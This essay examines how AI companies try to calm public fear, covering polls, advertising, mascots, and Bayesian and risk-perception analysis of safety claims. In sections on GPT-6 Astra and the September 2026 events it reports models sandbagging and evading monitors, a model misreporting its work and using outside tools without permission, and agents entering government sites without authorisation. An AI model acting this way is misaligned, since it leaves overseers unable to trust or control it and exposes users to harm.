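# When AI developers' efforts to reduce public fear become a safety problem

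## What AI companies are doing to calm the public

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies build software that writes, reasons and, increasingly, acts for its user. Their best-known products are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions in ordinary language. In September 2026 OpenAI and Meta also released new agents, which take a goal, connect to a person's email or calendar, and work with little supervision. AI executives have warned for years that the technology could replace jobs and might even threaten human survival. But they also have to sell it to a public that has grown wary, and their companies now put a good deal of money and ingenuity into making people less afraid.

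### Reassurance and its neighbours

Reassurance is a message, true or false, meant to lower people's concern about a hazard. A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is harmless is offering reassurance, and so is a salesman who calls a bad investment safe.

OpenAI's launch of a line of agents called Dots on 29 September 2026 is a clear example. The company had just abandoned a newer model that deceived users in testing. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of Casey Newton's report for the newsletter Platformer, chief executive Sam Altman and other executives "went to some lengths" to tell users that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra instead. OpenAI calls that earlier model much better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what people want. The executives may well have been right, but they were still trying to make listeners less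 nervous about giving an agent access to their inboxes.

Information, by contrast, is meant to let people judge a hazard for themselves, whether the facts alarm or reassure them. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade oversight, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Those disclosures were not meant to reassure, but the same document includes a result that does. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Because one document can both inform and reassure, it makes more sense to classify individual statements than whole documents.

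Product advertising aims to make people want something. Meta planned to promote its Oakley AI glasses during the 2026 Super Bowl, and such an advertisement need not address anyone's fears. Lobbying and political spending are aimed at lawmakers and elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna have supported Leading the Future, a political group active on AI. OpenAI described that support as personal in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), and said that it does not direct the group and has given nothing to any super PAC, a type of American committee that can spend without limit on elections.

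Efforts to calm the public can overlap with ordinary marketing. A commercial that shows AI saving somebody time at work sells a product and also answers the worry that AI is bad for workers. It is hard for outsiders to tell which purpose a company had in mind, and that affects everything below about money.

### What the public thinks

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. For the latest round, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Pew surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. All figures in the table are percentages.

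| Year | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in Americans' concern about AI came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the first months after ChatGPT's release, when concern rose by 14 points. It has since stayed between 50% and 52%, and those differences are too small to be meaningful given the 2026 survey's margin of error of 1.8 points.

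The exception is adults under 30. This group's concern kept rising, including by eight points in the last year, and passed 50% for the first time in 2026. The share who feel more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%. Adults under 30 used to be less worried than older adults but are now about as worried as people in their thirties and forties.

In 2021, at the start of the series, interviewers described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, but later rounds left this description out, according to the full questionnaire results (Pew Research Center, 2026). The change probably made little difference, since the December 2022 round used the newer wording and its result was only one point higher than the 2021 result.

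A more serious limit is that the question measures a balance of feelings, not risk perception, which is how likely, how bad and how controllable people judge a hazard to be. Someone worried about spam and someone worried about human extinction could both be counted in the 52%. Pew's question on jobs is more specific. In June 2026, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more jobs.

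Many Americans use chatbots despite public worry about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that 49% use chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, though the wording of the question changed in between. About a quarter of adults use one daily. Among all adults, 30% said that chatbots help their productivity and 5% said that they hurt it. But 63% said that AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% said too slowly, and 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected it to be good.

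The age pattern suggests a good deal of overlap between people who use AI and people who worry about it. Younger adults stand out for using AI and are also the most likely to expect harm from it. So companies have little trouble getting people to try AI, but more trouble earning their trust. About six in ten adults in the survey lack confidence that American companies will develop and use AI responsibly. The government does no better, with 67% expressing little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI.

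In a newer poll, from the early autumn of 2026, Morning Consult questioned 1,300 consumers online for the Wall Street Journal. 凤凰网's *AI越来越让人害怕，科技公司为什么突然集体开始“卖萌”？* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the Journal's article, reports that more than half agreed that AI poses an existential threat to society, and almost 70% worried about AI replacing jobs. The first figure deserves some caution because people tend to agree with statements pollsters show them, so a poll of this type usually finds more alarm than one that offers balanced options. The second figure is consistent with Pew's 71%.

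### Commercials, policy papers and cartoon characters

Advertising accounts for the largest sums on record. Digiday's *Facing ‘AI slop’ and a trust problem* (2026) cites an estimate by MediaRadar, an ad-tracking firm, that Microsoft, Meta, Google and others spent more than $473 million in 2025 to promote AI products. 凤凰网 reports a later MediaRadar estimate of $936 million in the United States since 2023 for a group that includes Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity. More than half of that was spent in the first eight months of 2026, which works out at over $58 million a month, compared with less than $13 million a month over the previous three years.

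The two estimates are inconsistent. Half of $936 million plus the $473 million for 2025 is more than $936 million, so MediaRadar must have counted different companies or advertisements, or revised its numbers. More importantly, it counted every kind of promotion, so the totals are only an upper limit on what these companies spent on advertising meant to reassure the public. The true amount could be far lower.

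OpenAI bought its first Super Bowl commercial in 2025 and reportedly planned another for 2026. The trade publication Digiday described the company's advertising as an attempt to relieve public anxiety. Morgan Seamark of the consultancy Triggers explained in Digiday that the advertiser tries to "overwhelm those negative associations with new positive ones." A commercial can do this without making any claim about the hazards of AI, which leaves a sceptical viewer with nothing to check.

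The companies have also hired marketing executives for this task. Digiday's *AI companies are staffing up for a reputation fight* reports that Microsoft AI recruited Andréa Mallard from Pinterest as its marketing chief in January 2026, shortly after the chipmaker Nvidia appointed Alison Wagonfeld as its first chief marketing officer.

OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings, and higher taxes on capital gains to support people whose work disappears. The company wanted governments to treat access to AI much as they once treated access to electricity, with subsidies where necessary. On safety, it proposed audits, incident reporting, and ways for the public to influence how AI systems behave. It also asked for faster construction of the energy infrastructure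 that AI needs, which is ordinary lobbying. The wealth fund is closer to reassurance, since it addresses the fear that 71% of Americans report by offering people a share of the proceeds.

Alongside the paper, OpenAI offered up to $100,000 for research and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, notes that the funding is for projects that advance the paper's proposals. Such research can still be good, but readers should know that OpenAI chose the questions.

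Training schemes offer people something more tangible. *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (Branch, 2026) lists several from the summer of 2026. Meta is starting an academy for tradespeople who will build its data centres. Anthropic's Claude Corps places young people in nonprofits to spread the use of AI, and OpenAI and Microsoft are working together to train teachers. An electrician who gets a job this way benefits whatever the sponsor's motives, but the job is little evidence of whether AI will destroy more work than it creates.

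AI companies have also introduced mascots. Meta's agent Muse has Jolly, an egg-shaped character with rosy cheeks. A life-size Jolly danced with visitors at Meta's Connect conference in September 2026, and the character has since appeared in television commercials and on billboards in New York and San Francisco. OpenAI's mascots, the Dots, are pink, blue, green, yellow or purple, and some wear glasses or a bow tie. They have names such as Iggy, Felipe and Todd. Users can change their looks and names, and OpenAI expects to use them in its advertising.

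Anthropic's Clawd, an orange pixel crab, is often listed among these efforts, but it is weak evidence of a plan to calm the public. Sam McAllister, an employee, made the crab in 2024 for product demonstrations, using code that Claude wrote. It caught on as a joke among programmers and became the mascot of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Anthropic gives out Clawd merchandise at developer events but does not use the character in consumer marketing.

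The idea that the other characters exist to reduce fear comes mainly from the Journal's reporting and from Allen Adamson, a branding consultant it interviewed. InternetUA's *Милі персонажі від OpenAI, Meta та Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same article, relays Adamson's reasoning that it is hard to be afraid of something cute and that people do not fear what they have named. This is plausible as a trade insight, though Adamson cites no experiment. If he is right, a cute character calms people regardless of how safe the agent is. For example, a Dot in a bow tie runs on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI found harder to monitor.

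### The last days of September 2026

Dots launched one day after some of the worst safety news OpenAI had announced about its own work. On Monday 28 September, Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

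The Associated Press called the decision a delay (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), while AFP called it a cancellation in its headline (*OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Cancellation is the better word, because Jain's team was turning to the safety of later models, according to Zeff, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for the following month list GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra but not their sibling, GPT-6.1 Astra.

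According to the same release notes, OpenAI introduced Dots on Tuesday 29 September, with GPT-6 Astra as the underlying model. This was one day after the news that the company had cancelled another model. The launch of the colourful characters was probably planned before that news rather than arranged to distract from it, since it took place at DevDay, OpenAI's annual conference for developers, and the product and its characters would have taken more than a day to design. OpenAI's executives could still choose how to talk about the cancellation at the launch, and they chose to contrast the model inside Dots with the one they had shelved.

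OpenAI issued warnings that month as well as reassurances. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. Whether such warnings are themselves a cause of public fear is disputed. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit for holding the model back but objected that a private firm should not make that decision.

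### What the companies say they are doing, and what critics see

In its June statement on political advocacy, OpenAI argued that the builders of such a powerful technology have a responsibility to be clear about their values and policies, and that governments, workers and the public should help shape AI's future. It presented the industrial policy paper as the start of a conversation. Jain similarly explained the September cancellation as a commitment to safety, both inside the company and in the hands of users.

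J.B. Branch, who directs AI policy at the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, does not believe much of this. Branch argues that technology companies are treating an accountability problem as a public relations problem. In Branch's view, people distrust the companies because their social media harmed children, they trained AI on books and art without permission, and they laid off workers while promising more layoffs. Branch offers no direct evidence of what the companies intend, and Public Citizen campaigns for regulation that many of them resist. But if the companies' conduct caused the distrust, a fellowship scheme does not address the cause, whatever they intend by it. Branch accepts that the schemes may help some workers and teachers.

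Eryk Salvaggio makes a more concrete criticism in Tech Policy Press, comparing the April paper with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits of the most advanced models, incident reports and whistleblower protection. OpenAI opposed the bill and urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. The company's paper then recommended audits and incident reports. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to the details, or to a single state making the rules. Even so, a reader of the paper would want to know about the veto. Salvaggio's complaint that OpenAI changes the subject to imaginary problems of the distant future is less convincing. By September the company was withholding a model because it misled users, and there were plenty of incidents to report.

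Both critics treat the calming effort as a substitute for something better, and they may be right about some of it. But their case does not show that the public's level of fear is correct. Frightened and calm people alike can overestimate or underestimate a risk. Calibration is the match between the risk people perceive and the best available estimate of it, including its uncertainty. When does a company's reassurance improve calibration, when does it worsen it, and how can a message that calms people make the technology itself more dangerous?

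## When a calming message should change anyone's mind

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in ten of the days they gave a 10% chance of rain. A few hundred forecasts are enough to check this. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such track record, so we can only compare people's beliefs about it with the best estimate available at the time, including its uncertainty.

### Beliefs, feelings and behaviour

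People can be wrong about how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, whether anyone could stop it, and who would suffer. A message may improve one of these judgements and worsen another. Someone who heard that GPT-6 Astra drew fewer flags for misbehaviour than its predecessor, but not that it is harder to monitor, would learn something about how likely misbehaviour is but would probably overestimate OpenAI's control over the model. The company's proposed wealth fund would make losing a job less painful, but not less likely.

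The people who suffer from a risk are often not the people who manage it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks over three rounds, letting them read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers, governments and standards bodies. So a developer that calls a risk acceptable may be accepting it on other people's behalf.

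Calibration applies to beliefs, not to feelings or behaviour. A passenger can know the accident statistics, feel nervous at take-off and still fly twice a month. Pew asks people about their concern, which is a feeling, and their chatbot use, which is a behaviour. A calming campaign can improve people's mood or raise sales without changing how accurate their beliefs are.

People can be too anxious about AI and still underestimate its risks. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, researchers asked people in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and 35% among the public. If the experts are right, a message that convinced people such events are unlikely would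 make their beliefs less accurate, however anxious they already felt.

Some audiences seem to overestimate the risk of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of attendees at an event at Harvard University. Before the event began, the median attendee put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at between 40% and 60%. The median AI researcher gave 5% in response to a similar question in 2023. The attendees chose to come, so they are a poor guide to the general public, but a calming message could have improved their calibration.

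### When the experts disagree

The 5% estimate comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Later groups of experts have answered questions that sound alike but describe very different events, so the best available estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is not a single number.

| Respondents | Event | Estimate |
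|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, by 2030, from AI's dangerous capabilities | Mean 21.5% |
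| Expert panel, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |

Saeri and colleagues count an event that costs $100 billion as catastrophic even if it kills nobody. "Experts see a one-in-five chance of AI catastrophe by 2030" is therefore a defensible summary of their result, but a listener who took "catastrophe" to mean extinction would badly overestimate the severity. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

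Suppose a company told the public that AI researchers put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 5%. That is the correct median, but the mean was three times as high because some researchers gave much larger figures. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A message that hides this range miscalibrates its audience. So does a campaigner who cites only the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* (2026) gives as 99.99%. The same article reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei estimates 10% to 25%, and that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, offered 10% to 20% and told CNN that anybody who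 gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess."

Averaging people's estimates of AI risk does not resolve their disagreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who differed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The midpoint is about 10%, which neither group believes.

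*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests why the gap is so wide. The 111 AI experts surveyed tended to see AI either as a tool that people can switch off or as an agent that may develop drives of its own. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Reading more might make them worry more, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to take up safety research. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, so the sizes of the two groups are uncertain.

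The range also affects how people should interpret a number. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, while people outside hear it like a 10% chance of a plane crashing. A company could usefully explain this difference, as long as it did not imply that an uncertain risk is a small one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that little empirical evidence supports any of these probabilities and recommends other ways of expressing uncertainty. A calming message should at least give the range and say what event it refers to.

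### The likelihood test

How much a calming message should change someone's mind depends on how likely the company would be to send it if its system were dangerous, compared with how likely it would be if the system were safe. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × (chance of the message if dangerous ÷ chance of the message if safe)

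A hypothetical new AI system has a 10% chance of being seriously dangerous. Its developer would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous. The odds of danger start at 1 to 9, or 0.111. If the developer calls it safe, multiplying those odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.95 gives 0.094, a probability of about 8.6%. The statement therefore lowers the estimated risk by less than one and a half percentage points.

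Now suppose an outside auditor reviews 1,000 systems, of which 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. The auditor passes 90% of the safe systems and 20% of the dangerous ones.

| What the listener learns | Dangerous systems | Safe systems | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company says "safe" | 80 | 855 | 80 ÷ 935 = 8.6% |
| Company declines to say "safe" | 20 | 45 | 20 ÷ 65 = 31% |
| Audit passes the system | 20 | 810 | 20 ÷ 830 = 2.4% |
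| Audit fails the system | 80 | 90 | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% |

The company is right about 91% of the systems it calls safe, but 90% of all the systems are safe, so its assurance is weak evidence. The auditor approves fewer of the safe systems than the company does, but its approval is much stronger evidence of safety because it rarely approves a dangerous one.

Developers in this example almost always say "safe", so the company's assurance is weak evidence and its silence is informative. If the company called only 30 of the 100 dangerous systems safe, its assurance would lower a listener's estimate of the risk to 30 ÷ 885, or 3.4%. A company that wants people to believe its assurances therefore has a reason to admit when a system is dangerous.

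Repeating a calming message adds very little evidence. Ten commercials from one company making the same claim count as one piece of evidence, because whatever led the company to make the first would lead it to make the rest. Someone who mistook them for ten independent reports would multiply by 0.84 ten times and estimate the risk at about 2%, which is lower than the estimate after a successful audit.

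A statement that harms the speaker if people believe it can be very strong evidence. Suppose the company would announce a grave fault in 30 of the 100 dangerous systems but, by mistake, in only 9 of the 900 safe ones. The announcement would then raise the probability that a system is dangerous from 10% to 30 ÷ 39, or 77%. OpenAI's admission in September that GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users came with the loss of a product, so it is hard to explain unless the company had found a real problem. Alarming statements need the same scrutiny as calming ones, because the inference is weaker when alarm also helps the speaker, for instance by making a product sound powerful.

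### Cheap talk, silence and the choice of tests

The example took the company's habits as given. Economists have tried to work out what habits a self-interested speaker would have, and what a listener who understands this should believe.

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it is free to make and listeners cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and whose interests partly differ from the receiver's. In the model, the sender reveals only a rough category, even when it knows the precise figure. For example, suppose a developer privately scores its system's danger from 0 to 100. If the public believed exact scores, the developer would report a 40 as a 35. The public would learn to add 5, the developer would understate the danger further, and exact scores would soon be uninformative. Broad labels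 such as "low" and "high" can stay informative because moving from one to the other is a big step, and a developer with a middling score may not want the public to act as if the danger were negligible.

How much information a calming message conveys depends on how far the sender's interests overlap with the audience's. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk can reveal everything when interests are identical, but it reveals nothing when they are directly opposed. AI companies and the public are somewhere in between. Both would lose from a disaster, but the companies get the revenue from a release and the public bears much of the risk.

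When listeners can verify a claim, they can also learn from what the speaker leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes of apples who may keep quiet but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A seller who gives no number presumably has an empty box. Because buyers reason this way, the seller does best to reveal the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. Buyers assume the worst about anything he leaves out, so he discloses everything.

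By this logic, a developer that publishes no result for a well-known safety test deserves suspicion, but only if listeners know that it has the result. The company may not have run the test, or may not know how to measure the hazard. Milgrom assumed that buyers can detect concealment and did not explore the harder case in which they can't.

The claim must also be precise enough to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as much better aligned has a similar weakness, but another team could try to reproduce OpenAI's count of flags in simulated coding tasks. Grossman argues that when quality is too hard to verify, a seller can offer a warranty against a breakdown that everyone can observe.

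Most real messages fall between these two models. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the ends of a continuum, and a company's safety claims can fall anywhere between them. A false statement in a published safety document may lead to a lawsuit or damage the company's reputation, but a vague statement in a commercial carries almost no risk.

Audiences also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst one reported. Likewise, three excellent test results in a press release shouldn't impress anyone much if the company ran fifty tests.

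A company can influence even a perfectly rational audience by choosing which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor designs one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it, and the prosecutor must report every result truthfully.

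The same trick would work with AI safety tests. Suppose a regulator approves any system whose chance of being seriously dangerous is below 5%, and that chance is again 10% before testing. Out of 1,000 systems, a perfect test would pass only the 900 safe ones. The developer could instead propose a laxer test that also passes 47 of the 100 dangerous ones. A system that passes would then have a 47 in 947 chance of being dangerous, which is just under 5%, so the regulator would approve all 947. Almost half of the dangerous systems would reach the market without anyone lying or hiding a result.

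A rational audience's estimates, averaged over all the possible results, must equal its starting estimate. In the company example above, the audience's estimate falls to 8.6% for the 93.5% of systems that get the assurance and rises to 31% for the 6.5% that do not, which averages to 10%. A company can move such an audience across a threshold more often, but it cannot make it calmer on average by talking. If a campaign does make the public calmer on average with no change in the systems, at least some of the public is not updating rationally.

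### Selfish truths, partial truths and cartoon characters

A company's true claim can still inform people even if its only motive is to sell more subscriptions. Grossman's apple seller cares only about profit, and buyers still learn how many apples are in the box. A selfish motive raises the chance that the company would say the same thing if it were false, and verification lowers that chance. Altman had an obvious commercial motive when he told customers that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra and not on the cancelled model. That claim is still believable, because many employees would know if it were false. The claim that this model is safe enough to read people's email needs separate evidence.

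A true statistic can leave out the harm that matters. The halved number of flags for GPT-6 Astra could mean that the model misbehaves less. It could also mean that the model hides its misbehaviour better, and Astra did sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. Because a dangerous model could also draw fewer flags, the drop is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. OpenAI published both facts, so a careful reader could take the evasion into account, but someone who saw only the first fact in an advertisement could not.

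A cute mascot contains no claims, and a company can use one just as easily whether the agent behind it is safe or dangerous. The mascot is equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is one and a 10% risk estimate should stay at 10%. Milgrom calls a signal like this neutral. It may still make people feel better, and if they were too frightened to begin with, it may even bring their beliefs closer to the truth by luck.

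### Real people do not calculate odds

Hardly anyone applies Bayes' rule while watching an advertisement, and even experts respond to things that carry no evidence. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and asked others how likely this was to happen by certain years. The first format gave an answer of 17 years and the second gave 34. If a change of format can double a professional's forecast, advertisements can probably change people's views without giving them any evidence.

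But the likelihood test is a standard for messages, so it can be sound even if people don't reason that way. Many people already use a rough version of it when they dismiss a company's promise by saying "they would say that anyway."

A bigger problem is that nobody knows the true percentages, because no one has counted how often AI developers call dangerous systems safe. Still, a rough estimate of the ratio is enough to tell a demanding audit from a slogan, and people who disagree about the risk can agree on the ratio. After the audit in the example, someone who starts at 20%, like the concerned forecasters in 2023, should fall to about 5%, and a sceptic who starts at 0.12% should fall to about 0.03%. Both cut the odds by the same factor, though they still disagree about the risk.

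The objection seriously weakens the theory of disclosure, because silence reveals bad news only if people notice it and ask why. Grossman considers that a seller with a bad product might say nothing and let buyers assume average quality, but rules this out by assuming that buyers reason correctly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) surveys the many laboratory experiments that economists have since run on cheap talk. But the players in a typical experiment know what the sender stands to gain, while viewers of a commercial have to guess. If the public overlooks missing results, developers with bad news lose little by staying quiet, and those with good news gain less from proving it.

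Blanket cynicism is also a mistake. Someone who has learned to treat everything connected with an AI company as public relations will rightly ignore the mascot, but will also ignore the audit and so keep believing the risk is 10% when the evidence supports 2.4%.

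## Dread, the unknown and the fear of AI

Bayes' rule can show how much people should change their minds given new evidence, but it does not explain why they start out terrified of one hazard and relaxed about another. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s. In their main method, the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many qualities, and researchers look for patterns in the ratings.

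The method began as a reply to Chauncey Starr, who argued in 1969 that society had already found a roughly optimal balance of risks and benefits by trial and error. If so, accident records would show which risks people accept. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr's best-known result was that, for the same benefit, the public tolerates about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. But people may tolerate a risk without finding it acceptable, so Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), asked people directly which risks they found acceptable.

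### From thirty hazards to two factors

The participants in 1978 were 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. Some judged the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, while others judged the benefits. The least risky item got a score of 10, and an item that seemed twice as risky got 20.

Everyone then rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. Five were whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or years later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, and whether skill or care can prevent harm. The other four were whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it at gut level, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

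Averaging the answers gives a table of 30 hazards by nine qualities, many of which rise and fall together. For example, hazards that people choose freely also tend to seem controllable and well understood. Factor analysis condenses the table by finding the weighted combination of qualities that accounts for the most variation among the hazards, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what is left. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports that the first factor in the 1978 data accounted for 5.30 of the total variance of nine (one for each standardised quality), or 59%, and the second for 1.91, or 21%. Two scores per hazard therefore preserve about 80% of the variation in the nine qualities.

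Researchers choose names for the factors by looking at which qualities go with each. Dread risk covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfairly shared. Unknown risk covers those that seem new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood by science. The factors were less distinct in the original data than these labels suggest, because the rating for gut-level dread correlated about equally with both. The clearer division comes from later work, above all Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), which mapped 81 hazards using 18 qualities.

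Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in 2013 with 75 American adults recruited online. The participants' average ratings for four hazards show that a hazard can rate high on one factor and low on the other. A higher number means more of the quality named.

| Hazard | Gut-level dread | Kills many at once | Likely to be fatal | Delayed harm | Unknown to those exposed | Overall risk score |
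|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.28 | 5.97 | 5.71 | 4.39 | 3.59 | 64 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.56 | 4.10 | 4.68 | 2.23 | 2.14 | 50 |
| Pesticides | 3.67 | 3.81 | 4.19 | 5.23 | 4.41 | 31 |
| X-rays | 2.49 | 2.01 | 3.19 | 5.74 | 3.89 | 20 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both involve radiation, and participants thought the people exposed to them understood the risks about equally poorly. But participants dreaded nuclear power and were fairly calm about X-rays. Pesticides were the least understood of the four hazards, and dread of them fell between dread of nuclear power and dread of X-rays. Cars were familiar, and injuries from a crash didn't take years to become apparent.

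### Experts count deaths

In the late 1970s Slovic and colleagues also compared 95 laypeople with 15 professional risk assessors. The laypeople came from the League, a student group and the Active Club, a business and professional association. Each group ranked the 30 hazards, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Hazard | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
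| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' rankings followed the number of people each hazard kills in a year so closely that *Rating the Risks* (1979) concluded that the experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Laypeople's rankings followed deaths only moderately. Ignorance doesn't fully explain this difference, because laypeople who were asked for annual deaths gave answers somewhat like the technical estimates. They meant something broader by "risk". The table also shows that "the public" doesn't have one opinion, since the Active Club was much less worried about nuclear power and pesticides than the students were.

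Laypeople expected few nuclear deaths in an ordinary year but a great many in a disastrous one. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year was disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and put the odds against it at about two million to one in a given year. The death estimate excludes later cancers, and *Rating the Risks* concedes that technical estimates for power plants rest on uncertain inferences about processes that scientists do not fully understand. Still, much of the disagreement over nuclear power was about how bad a disaster could get, a question that evidence can inform.

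### Why an accident with few deaths can change an industry

An event's signal value is how much it seems to reveal about future harm, apart from the damage it did. A bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people has little signal value, because the crash reveals little about buses. If the steering of a new car model fails and three people die, the signal value is higher because every car of that model may be dangerous.

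Slovic and colleagues tested the idea by asking 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. The deadliest was a meteorite that hit a stadium and killed 4,000 people. Another was a reactor meltdown that released radiation only inside the plant and killed one person. The women's ratings of grief and suffering rose with the number of deaths. But their ratings of how worried they would be, and of how much effort society should put into preventing a repeat, depended on how informative the accident seemed and were unrelated to the death toll.

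In a larger study, 78 students imagined an accident that killed one or two people for each of 30 real hazards. They rated how far each accident would serve as a warning of similar or worse ones, a measure called signal value. Average signal value correlated at 0.58 with a hazard's dread score (34% of the variation between hazards) and at 0.71 with its unknown score (50%). Together, the two scores account for about 84% of the variation. So a small accident alarms people most when they already dread the technology and think it is poorly understood.

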